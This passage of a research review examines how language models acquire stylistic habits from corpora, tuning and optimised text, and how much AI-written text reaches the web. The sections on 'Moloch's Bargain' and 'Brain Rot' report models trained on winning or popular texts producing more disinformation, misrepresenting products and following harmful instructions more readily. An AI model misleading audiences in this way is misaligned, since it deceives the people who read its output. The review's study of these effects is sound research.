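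A base model may overuse "delve" because its corpus contains text from earlier tuned models, so the overuse doesn't rule out tuning as the original cause. This could explain Llama 3.1's frequent use of "delve into". A habit that first appears during tuning may also have been learned from the corpus, since a base model may learn from web pages how chatbots write but use that style only after fine-tuning teaches it to act as a chatbot. *The One-Word Census* offers some support for this, since the base models already gave high probabilities to the answers that fine-tuning later made dominant.

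So far, contamination does not seem to have changed every aspect of base models' style. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on data up to December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, yet it matched human genres better than davinci-002. But this may be because it is a newer model, and broad grammatical measures could miss a sharp increase in a few phrases.

A better experiment would train the same model from scratch on three corpora of equal size: one from before 1931, one ending in 2021 and one from the present. The first has no web writing, the second has optimised web writing but few chatbot answers, and the third has both. Comparing the second and third models before tuning would show how much recent changes in the corpus, including the spread of chatbot text, affected style. The difference between the first two would also reflect a century of other changes in English, so researchers would need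 versions of the 2021 corpus with different amounts of optimised writing.

Researchers would then tune some copies of each model only on examples written by people, and others only on examples written by chatbots. Further copies would start with the human examples and add preference tuning, using choices from human judges, choices from AI judges or randomly shuffled choices. If judges' taste causes a habit, the habit should appear after tuning on real choices but not on shuffled ones, whichever corpus the model was trained on. If tuning mainly brings out a style learned from chatbot text, the same examples and judges should produce a much stronger habit in the model trained on the present-day corpus than in the one trained on the 2021 corpus.

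*Introducing talkie* describes a part of this experiment that already exists, a "modern twin" with the same architecture as talkie but trained on recent web text. Researchers could tune the twin with the same examples and judge as talkie, then count lists and "not X but Y" in both models' answers to see whether the modern corpus adds anything to the effect of tuning. Repeating the process with a different judge would show how much of the habit depends on the judge's preferences.

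## Whether models take on the habits of optimised text

Talkie began to write in lists after tuning, although its corpus contained no modern web articles, so tuning can create a habit by itself. It is harder to establish how much a model picks up from optimised text in its corpus. Models clearly take on the general character of the corpus they are pretrained on. Further training on popular or winning texts also changes them, but the experiments mostly measured abilities and false claims, and seldom counted habits of wording.

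### Traces of a corpus in a model's writing

Developers build most public web corpora from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, but use different rules for extracting text, removing duplicates and rejecting poor pages. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) investigated whether these differences reach a model's writing. They trained a small language model to identify which corpus a passage came from. With three similarly prepared corpora, it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. When the task was to tell just two of the corpora apart, the model was right about 88% of the time and two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time.

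The main test used three base models, each trained on a different corpus. Mansour and Heckel had each model generate 8,192 passages, each starting from a single token (a word or part of a word). The classifier, trained only on the original corpora, matched 89.15% of these passages to the corpus their model was trained on. It scored 89.76% on passages from the corpora themselves, so the models had reproduced almost everything the classifier relied on.

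The method can also estimate the mixture of sources in a corpus. When models were trained on known mixtures of books, computer code, Wikipedia and web pages, the share of their output that the classifier assigned to each source was close to that source's share of the training data. Riis proved that an idealised learner reproduces the frequencies in its pretraining corpus, and these real models came fairly close to doing so.

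The classifier, however, may have recognised mostly layout and subject matter rather than style. One of the three corpora, DCLM-Baseline, has blank lines between many of its sentences because the extraction software put them there. Another, FineWeb-Edu, consists mostly of educational and scientific pages. In a separate test with two other corpora, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4% when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting. A simpler classifier that saw only how often each word occurred was right 63.5% of the time. Wording does differ between corpora, but layout is easier to detect. Mansour and Heckel did not repeat these checks on the models' output, so the result does not show how faithfully a model copies a convention such as "not X but Y".

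DCLM-Baseline would be a good place to look for such conventions because readers' votes helped determine its contents. Its developers trained a filter to favour pages resembling either synthetic chatbot answers or high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page that nobody had voted on could get in because it resembled an upvoted post. Researchers could count conventions in the pages before and after filtering, and then in the output of models trained on each version.

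Refusing requests is a habit that later models could have learned from chatbot text. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted as refusals the answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their tuned versions refused 90%. LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release, still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. The two newer base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, often refused in the style of a chatbot.

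The newer models may have learned this manner from ChatGPT answers posted on the web. But readers of the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next version of Qwen, had deliberately included text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, along with examples of instructions and answers. They may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google had also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus, and LLaMA 1 was a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request.

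The wording of the prompt also affects how often a base model refuses. Pythia 12B, another base model trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests after a plain prompt, and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. Three models and an informal comparison of their wording are therefore weak evidence that chatbot text leaked in from the web. Whether such text leaked in or was added deliberately matters for the feedback loop, because a developer can stop adding synthetic text but can't easily remove chatbot answers from millions of web pages.

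Deliberately training a model on a chatbot's answers can pass on the chatbot's style. Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o. A strong classifier could tell the two models' answers apart 97.4% of the time before this training and 79.8% afterwards. Their small classifier could distinguish GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3 on two sets of prompts but not on a third, popular set. They suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to the third set.

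### Training on popular posts

Frye's "optimization funnel" assumes that models absorb the style of popular social media. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models on posts from Twitter (now X) and tested for a different effect, a decline in ability. They ran two experiments, each with its own definition of junk posts.

The first experiment defined junk posts as those with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second experiment defined junk by content instead. GPT-4o-mini labelled a post as junk if it contained, for example, a conspiracy theory, clickbait or boasting about an expensive lifestyle, and as high quality if it was accurate and thoughtful. These labels matched the judgment of three human annotators 76% of the time.

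Each junk set and each comparison set contained 1.22 million tokens, so the amount of text cannot explain differences in the results. The researchers further trained four finished models: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Thinking. They trained some copies only on junk, some only on the comparison posts, and others on mixtures. They then trained every copy on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, because training on raw posts makes a chatbot worse at following instructions.

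The table shows the results for Llama 3. The reasoning score is the percentage of difficult school science questions that the model answered correctly when asked to think step by step. The long-text score measures how well the model found and combined information in passages of about 4,000 tokens.

| Junk share of posts | Reasoning, junk by engagement | Reasoning, junk by content | Long text, junk by engagement | Long text, junk by content |
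|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 |
| Original model | 77.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

Scores generally fell as the share of junk defined by engagement rose, as one would expect if the junk caused the decline. But a junk share of 20% made almost no difference, and junk defined by content did little harm until it replaced all the other posts. The lower shares are more relevant to ordinary corpora, since even in the Twitter data only 2.8% of posts had more than 500 interactions.

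Llama 3 was also the most sensitive of the four models. Its reasoning score was 14.9 points lower after junk selected by engagement than after the comparison posts, while the gap for the others was between 3.9 and 6.7 points. The results for safety and personality varied more. Llama 3 became more willing to follow harmful instructions, with a risk score of 88.8 out of 100 after junk and 68.0 after the comparison posts. Its psychopathy score on a personality test rose from 39.7 to 75.7, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose only from 0.3 to 1.1. The evidence that models develop dark personalities therefore comes largely from one model.

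The clearest change in Llama 3's writing was that it skipped its reasoning more often. After training on short, popular posts, it gave no reasoning in 74.8% of its wrong answers to the science questions, compared with 29.8% after training on short posts not selected for popularity.

Further instruction tuning repaired part of the damage. Before instruction tuning, the model trained on junk selected by engagement scored 29.6 on long texts, and the standard 5,000 examples raised this to about 71. With 50,000 examples, the model still scored 9 points lower than the original on long texts and 17.3 points lower on reasoning, and its risk score was 17.4 points higher. Training on clean web pages repaired less. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage lasts, though they used general instruction data and did not try examples designed to restore step-by-step reasoning.

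### How much of the decline comes from popularity

Short posts could do this damage even if they weren't popular, so Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment, selecting posts by length alone and by popularity alone. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, with a gap of 16.6 points between junk and comparison posts, against 10.0 for length. Length had the larger effect for long texts (16.9 points against 13.7) and for harmful instructions (28.6 against 6.4).

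Popularity is an imperfect measure of optimisation, because a dull post by a celebrity can get thousands of likes. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the comparison posts and used "I" more often, but any of these differences could reflect length, topic or author rather than optimisation.

Two further comparisons suggest that much of the decline had nothing to do with popularity. Llama 3's reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 66.6 when it trained on ordinary web pages instead of posts, and to 66.8 when it trained on randomly chosen posts. Each fall is more than half of the 20-point fall after training on junk selected by engagement. Continuing to train a finished chatbot on raw text apparently does a good deal of harm, whatever the text is.

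The web pages lowered the score on long texts only slightly, but the random posts lowered it from 93.9 to 76.4. Selecting short, popular posts lowered it only another 5.4 points, to 71.0. About half of all the posts had 30 tokens or fewer, so a random sample already contained many short posts.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, an earlier version of the study submitted anonymously to ICLR 2026, called data quality "a causal driver" of declining ability, whereas the revision says that the social effects of data "could be" one. The earlier version also allowed comparison posts to have up to 500 interactions, and Llama 3 scored 74.9 on reasoning after training on them. The revision used posts with no engagement, and the score was 72.1. If popularity itself were harmful, removing the moderately popular posts should have raised the score. It fell by 2.8 points instead, although that difference may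 be chance.

The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The gap on long texts between models trained on junk posts and those trained on comparison posts was 18.7 points at the standard rate and 4.3 points at a tenth of that rate. Xing and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, on junk, and its score on the science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7. But this test had no comparison group, so the drop could be due to the junk or to further training of any kind.

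The experiment differs most from ordinary pretraining in its timing. The models were trained on the posts after they had become chatbots, and on no other text at that stage. In ordinary pretraining, the same posts would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens, and all the tuning would come later. The results apply more directly to updating a finished model with fresh social media text, as a company might do.

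The researchers also did not measure whether the models wrote like popular posts. They could do this by counting hashtags, exclamation marks, clickbait words and negative language in the models' answers, as they did in the training posts. If those features were more common after training on popular posts than after training on unpopular posts of the same length, the models would have picked up a habit of optimised text.

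### Training on the version that wins

Models may learn a habit more readily if they see many winning texts written for the same purpose. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts that had won over a simulated audience. Each model wrote two versions of a text about a real product, political candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose a version, and the model trained on the majority's choice. This is close to one round of Ferbach and colleagues' selection loop with two candidates. A second training method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

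After training, the models beat their earlier versions in 50.1% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the task and method. In the one case that El and Zou checked with people, participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). As in Juzek and Ward's test of raters, the reported significance is too high because the calculation treats repeated choices by the same 38 people as independent.

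El and Zou named the paper for the harmful side effects that they think come with competitive success. They report up to 188.6% more disinformation in social media posts, a relative increase that corresponds to a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented a product rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43%, or about five more pitches in a thousand. The share of Llama's social media posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the method that used comments.

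"Disinformation" here meant only that a text contained a number or quantitative claim missing from its source, as judged by GPT-4o. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article's figure was at least 78. This factual error needn't be an attempt to deceive, and the check would miss a false story without numbers.

The results for populist language are more relevant to writing conventions. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which appeared in 21% to 27% of campaign speeches before training. They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language increased by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points with both audiences, both models and both training methods. But with the new audience, disinformation in speeches did not change on average,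 and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell slightly.

The sales pitches also contain familiar promotional language. For a watch case, the original Llama or Qwen model wrote a pitch with no claim about the material. After training on winning pitches, the model used the phrase "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it advertised soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. This is one selected example, and El and Zou did not count promotional adjectives across all the pitches.

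The increase in populist language is probably the best evidence here that training on winning texts can strengthen a rhetorical habit. However, GPT-4o-mini chose the winners, so the speeches may reflect its predictions of what voters like rather than what real voters like. El and Zou also compared the trained models only with the original models. In the Twitter study, further training on ordinary web pages changed Llama 3 considerably, so some of that increase might have occurred whichever speeches the models trained on. Training other copies on randomly chosen speeches would show how much selecting the winners contributed.

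### Storytelling as an inherited habit

Human writers also hold readers' attention with larger patterns, such as a conflict that builds towards a resolution or an underdog who wins. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn these patterns from their training text and increasingly follow them in long conversations. A chatbot might introduce an unexpected complication or turn the user's problem into a struggle because stories often develop that way.

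This hypothesis comes from a literature review, and the evidence for it is indirect. For example, Rigby and colleagues cite a study in which models played virtuous characters convincingly but became less faithful to their roles as the characters became more villainous. The study attributes this mainly to safety training. Rigby and colleagues suggest that safety training itself reflects a preference for good characters in human writing, but the study did not test this. They acknowledge that none of the work they reviewed isolates the effect of storytelling patterns in long conversations. They searched for "AI" and "Human Writing", so they may have missed relevant studies that used other terms.

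Rigby and colleagues raise several objections to their own hypothesis. RLHF changes models a great deal after pretraining, so a chatbot may tell stories too readily because its raters liked stories, just as they may have liked "delve". A perhaps more fundamental objection, they say, is that models learn to solve mathematical problems and write code, and storytelling patterns are unlikely to explain those abilities. Technical and explanatory writing may shape models' behaviour more than stories do. Rigby and colleagues also note that people in one study could often tell a model's moral arguments from human ones, and rated the model's as better. A model that only copied human storytelling should be harder to tell apart from people.

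One proposed test is to score conversations of at least 20 turns for roles such as hero, antagonist and underdog. If the scores did not rise as conversations got longer, that would count against the hypothesis. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the user's messages or the model's tuning could also cause it.

They also propose a better test of the corpus's influence. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on texts with a classic story structure and another on neutral texts of the same length, then compare their behaviour on unrelated tasks. Using a base model would remove most of the uncertainty about RLHF. If the copy trained on stories also answered a request for a recipe or a tax explanation with a tale of struggle and triumph, the habit would have spread beyond the kind of text it was learned from.

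## How much AI-written text reaches training corpora

The strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on λ, the share of a training corpus that models wrote. Suppose models use "not X but Y" three times as often as it appears in their training corpus. With a λ of 3%, they would eventually use it 3.2 times as often as humans do, compared with 3 times if there were no loop. With a λ of 24%, they would use it about 8 times as often. In August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained AI-assisted text, according to the largest study so far, but the share in a training corpus could be very different.

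### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Few web pages disclose whether a model helped write them, so researchers use a detector, a program that classifies a text by its wording. Counting the flagged pages isn't enough, because detectors flag some human pages and miss some AI-assisted ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts it catches, and its specificity is the share of human texts it clears. If p is the true prevalence, the share of pages flagged is

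q = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the AI pages that the detector catches, and the second counts the human pages that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages as AI-written. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, the true prevalence is 6.7%, because nearly half of the flagged pages are human-written. If its sensitivity is 0.50 and its specificity is 0.99, the true prevalence is 18.4%, because it misses half of the AI-written pages.

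The formula gives a negative estimate when a detector flags fewer pages than expected from its error rate on human text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction for a different classifier, sets such estimates to zero. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same on the studied pages as on the texts used to measure them.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because any flag on a text from before chatbots is almost certainly a mistake. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated specificity using research papers from 2020 to 2022. They assumed that the detector missed no AI text, so if it did miss some, their estimate of the share of AI-written text is too low. Measuring sensitivity requires texts known to be model-written, which may be easier or harder to detect than AI text on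 the web.

### A quarter of web pages or a tenth

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots spanning January 2019 to August 2026. They ran open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled human and AI texts, on every page. On pages with English text, they also ran Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models.

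The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as controls. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages and 28.5% of their pages that mixed English with another language. These flags were probably mistakes, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages. The error rate varied with a page's length, domain and position in the web's network of links, so the researchers estimated specificity separately for different kinds of page. They estimated sensitivity using collections of AI-written texts. Open Pangram detected about 72% of the fully AI-written English texts in one large collection, but only 36% of the AI texts in other languages.

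After these corrections, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up about 58% of the pages Common Crawl captured. It leaves out most short posts and everything behind a login.

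AI-assisted text was less common on central sites, which are those that many other well-linked sites link to. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as large platforms and international institutions, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages. It was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 29.5% on .com sites. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites would therefore collect less AI text than one who samples pages at random. Page length increases the amount collected, because long pages contribute more words to a corpus and more often contain AI text. About 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained it, twice the share of pages with fewer than 150.

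The stated margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrower than the real uncertainty. After 2022, detectors could be flagging more text because there is more AI text or because they misclassify more human text. The main analysis allows each detector's error rates to change once, after the control period. In a smaller trial, the researchers let specificity change between snapshots throughout, and the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

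The two detectors also disagreed. In the latest snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged, although it had caught 34% to 73% of the AI texts in benchmark collections. Either Binoculars misses most of the recent AI text or many of open Pangram's flags are wrong. The 24% figure depends mainly on open Pangram.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same open detector and found a much lower figure. The study took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

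| Study | Pages covered | Share with AI-assisted text | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | No |

The difference between 10% and 35% comes from the age of the pages. If the dated pages were typical, the two figures would imply that only a little over a quarter of all pages were newer than ChatGPT. But Pew Research Center points out that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the dated pages may not be typical. Even if AI's share of new pages has stopped growing, its share of all pages can keep rising for years as new pages replace old ones. This may already be happening, since Visokay and colleagues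 cite an analysis by the company Graphite in which AI's share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

Comparing only English pages widens the gap between the studies, because the comparable figure is then 33% rather than 24%. Pages with little text explain part of the gap. If 58% of English pages have enough text to qualify and the rest contain no AI text, 33% of the qualifying pages is 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it.

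The detector's threshold may account for some of the remaining difference. Open Pangram scores each page from 0 to 1, and Pew counted pages that scored at least 0.2. At that threshold, the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of the English-only control pages in the larger study, so Pew's threshold was probably stricter. A stricter threshold also misses more AI text, and Pew did not correct for misses. Correcting Pew's 10% figure using a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.72 would raise it to 12.7%. The industry figure of 74.2% that Liu and Han cite is much higher because it covers only new pages and counts those with any detectable AI text.

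Pew Research Center's results support one part of the larger study. Pew also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 pages from seven snapshots and found the same upward trend. That detector flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, so the open version's false positives are unlikely to explain the rise. This makes it more likely that Binoculars misses recent AI text. However, Pangram made both detectors, so both could misclassify text by people who now write like chatbots.

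Counts of individual features are harder to interpret. In pages newer than ChatGPT, Bestvater and colleagues found that constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 1.88 by late 2023 and 2.36 in 2026. If AI-assisted pages make up 35% of these pages and caused the whole increase, they would have to use the pattern about six times as often as the other pages when the increase is measured from early 2023, but less than twice as often when it is measured from late 2023.

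### Human text that looks machine-written

Detectors recognise AI text by its style, but some human writing already had a similar style before chatbots existed because of competition. A detector that treats promotional adjectives as signs of AI, for example, will flag optimised human writing more often than plain human writing.

The control pages give mixed evidence that detectors mistake commercial human writing for AI text. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of old English pages on .com sites and 2.2% on .edu sites, which fits the idea that commercial writing looks more like AI. Binoculars showed the opposite pattern, with 3.0% on .com sites and 4.9% on .edu sites. Open Pangram's mistakes also clustered on particular sites, and Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates triggered them rather than the writing itself. Researchers could run a better test using the product reviews that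 Bevendorff and colleagues saved before ChatGPT's release, by comparing how often detectors flag reviews that ranked well in search and plainer pages about the same products.

Control pages can correct for optimisation that existed before 2022, but not for later changes in human writing, such as sellers adapting to chatbots or readers picking up chatbot habits. These changes lower the detector's specificity without anyone noticing. In the first example above, the detector flagged 10% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives a prevalence of 6.7%. If specificity had since fallen to 0.92, the true prevalence would be 2.8%, and a researcher who kept using the old value would mistake a change in human style for AI text.

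Editing causes errors in AI detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors often flagged human abstracts that AI had polished, but missed most AI text that a rewriting tool had disguised. Whether flagging a polished abstract is a mistake depends on how much editing counts as AI assistance, which varies between detectors. In the essays and scientific texts that Visokay and colleagues examined, Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than 75% model-written, while the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than 25% model-written.

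A page's style may matter more to the feedback loop than who wrote it, since editors can remove a model's habits from its text and people can have the same habits without using a model. Detector flags are an imperfect measure of style, because editing may remove most signs of AI but leave one habit untouched, as happened with "rather than" in the research papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues studied. Counting a habit directly in a corpus avoids this problem, but the count alone can't show where the habit came from.

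### AI text in released corpora

A training corpus usually combines many years of web pages, and the older pages contain almost no AI text. Suppose a developer combines ten yearly snapshots of equal size, and only the last three contain AI text, at 5%, 10% and 15%. AI text then makes up 3% of the whole corpus, a fifth of its share in the newest snapshot.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three public corpora filtered from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (ending in 2022). They ran a detector on samples from FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC and averaged its estimated probability of AI authorship for each year. The average was flat before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. The combined frequency of four markers typical of AI text, "delve", "rich tapestry", "it's important to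 note" and "as a large language model", followed the same pattern.

They did not score DCLM-Baseline for AI text because its pages are too old to contain much of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) likewise says there is probably only a small amount in DCLM-Pool, the larger collection of pre-2023 pages that DCLM-Baseline comes from. A model trained on either should therefore have learned little from web pages written with chatbots.

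This is good evidence that AI-assisted text gets through filters and into real corpora, but it doesn't establish how much does. An average probability is not the share of text that is AI-assisted, and Thomas and colleagues did not correct it for the detector's errors.

Other features of the corpora had been changing long before 2022. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and their topics, grammar and vocabulary moved steadily away from those of 2013. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to visit many more sites, so some of the change reflects how the archive collected pages rather than how people wrote. AI text cannot have caused trends that began before it was common, although Thomas and colleagues suggest it may have accelerated them.

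These older trends make the detector result more convincing. The corpora changed considerably over nine years without raising the detector's average, so the later rise is probably not just more of the same changes. People imitating chatbots could still explain part of the rise.

### Testing a corpus of unknown origin

A developer who buys or collects a corpus may want to know whether it contains a lot of AI text without judging every page. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose comparing the corpus as a whole with a reference sample from before chatbots. They calculate three statistics for each document and average them over the corpus, leaving out the most extreme values:

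- Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It tends to fall when models train on generated text.
- The frequency of short word sequences falls from the most common to the rarest, and it falls faster in text that has lost rare sequences.
- Three small language models each measure how predictable the document is. They tend to disagree less about AI text than about human text.

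The corpus's score is its distance from the reference sample,

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f contains the three averages for the corpus, μ contains their usual values in clean text, and Σ describes how much they vary and how closely they move together. If the statistics were unrelated, a corpus that was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the usual values would score √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. If two of them normally move together, the formula avoids counting the same difference twice.

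The researchers set a threshold by repeatedly drawing samples of clean text from a separate pool and finding the score that only 5% of them exceed. In tests on six kinds of clean text, this gave false-positive rates between 4.4% and 6.7%. A simpler method, which took the threshold from the 15 reference documents, wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts. But five of the six kinds came from templates, so results could differ for real legal or clinical writing.

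The evidence that the score detects AI text is also limited. In the main test, the researchers built 36 tiny corpora by mixing a few ordinary sentences with repetitive ones they had written themselves. The score's correlation with the true share of repetitive text was 0.93, but lexical diversity alone reached 0.97. A few tests with real model output had some success, but with only 12 human and 12 generated documents in each group. Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared their method with simply running an ordinary detector on each document and averaging the results. The method is also slow. Its three models would need at least 155 days on a single processor core to screen a billion tokens. Graphics processors would be faster, but the researchers had none to test.

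A high score means only that a corpus differs from the reference sample. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so unusually varied human writing would score highly too. Search-optimised product reviews might also score as synthetic, because they tend to be repetitive. Web text was becoming easier to compress years before ChatGPT, so a reference sample from 2013 might lead the method to flag human text from 2021. Developers could check for this by scoring collections from each year before 2022, when any flag would be a false alarm.

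### What filters remove and what developers add

Filters remove most crude machine text. The program Nepenthes traps web crawlers in a maze of automatically generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb's filters keep 3.0% of archived maze pages. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb contained 36 of these pages, and one page reached the released corpus. The language filter classified its nonsensical text as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent text is harder to exclude. Pages that researchers had altered to mislead models passed the filters about as often as the unaltered versions.

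Some filters may even favour AI text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common method in which a developer chooses high-quality texts, trains a classifier to recognise similar ones, and keeps the web pages that score highest. The chosen texts may come from a language model, as some did for DCLM's filter. *GneissWeb* (2025) used that filter together with another trained on synthetic text and on pages that a model had rated as educational. According to *AttentionInfluence* (2025), the developers of FineWeb-Edu and Llama 3 also trained classifiers on a language model's judgments.

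Such a filter can also select for traits other than quality. *Gaperon* (2025) tested how four filters ranked questions from standard AI tests among ordinary web pages. The filters that helped models learn most from a given amount of data generally ranked the test questions higher. A filter trained on chatbot answers might similarly favour pages in a chatbot's style, but none of these studies measured this.

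Quality filtering could greatly raise or lower the share of AI text in a corpus. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text and a filter keeps 10% of the human pages. If it keeps 15% of the AI pages, their share rises to 32%, and if it keeps only 3%, their share falls to 9%. Thomas and colleagues found that the average quality score in FineWeb-Edu barely changed from year to year, but the corpus contains only pages that passed the filter, so this doesn't settle whether filtering raises or lowers the AI share. Researchers would need to run the same AI-text detector on the pages before and after filtering.

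Developers also add model-written text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests ways to have a model rewrite web pages in formats such as tutorials, and one version produced about 10.5 million documents. The information comes from the original page, but the model supplies much of the wording, so its habits may enter the corpus even if the page lacked them. Nemotron-CC also contains synthetic text, which Thomas and colleagues left out of their yearly scores, so those scores understate how much of the full corpus models wrote.

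Outside researchers cannot make these measurements for the leading commercial models because the developers generally don't disclose how much weight each source receives, how much synthetic text they add or how much AI text their filters remove. Even a public corpus may lack the necessary information. Thomas and colleagues could not include the second version of Nemotron-CC because its documents are undated. A company could help without releasing any text by publishing the share of each year's pages that a named detector flags before and after filtering, and the weight those pages receive in training.

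## Whether writers adopt, avoid or pass on what models write

How many of a model's habits enter a corpus depends on what writers do with the model's text, as well as on the share of the corpus that is AI-assisted. Writers can delete "delve" from a chatbot's draft, leave it in, or start using it in text they write themselves. Most research on these choices counts words in scientific papers, because millions of abstracts are dated and many predate ChatGPT.

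### Counting surplus words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applies to words a method used to estimate the death toll of the COVID pandemic, in which researchers compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues calculated the share of abstracts that contained each word in each year, using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed dated 2010 to 2024. They then drew a straight line through a word's shares for 2021 and 2022, extended it to 2024 and compared this expected share with the actual one. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it.

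They measured the surplus in two ways. The ratio of a word's actual share of abstracts to its expected share highlights rare words, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The difference between the two shares highlights common words, such as "potential", whose actual share was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The expected shares extend the earlier trend, so they account for words that were already spreading before 2022, such as promotional adjectives, but two years is a short time from which to judge a trend.

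Events such as epidemics can also make words suddenly more common, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. In 2017, "Zika" appeared in 40 times as many abstracts as expected. In 2021, during the pandemic, there were 190 surplus words, almost all of which named a subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, including 379 style words that could appear in a paper on any subject.

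If nothing else made "potential" more common, its gap implies that people used AI on at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts. A group of words gives a higher figure, because an abstract counts if it contains any of them. The gap was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 points for a separate group of ten common ones, including "comprehensive", "crucial" and "insights". Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024 were AI-assisted. This is a minimum because it misses AI-assisted abstracts that contain none of the words and those that would have contained one without AI.

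### From a floor to an estimate

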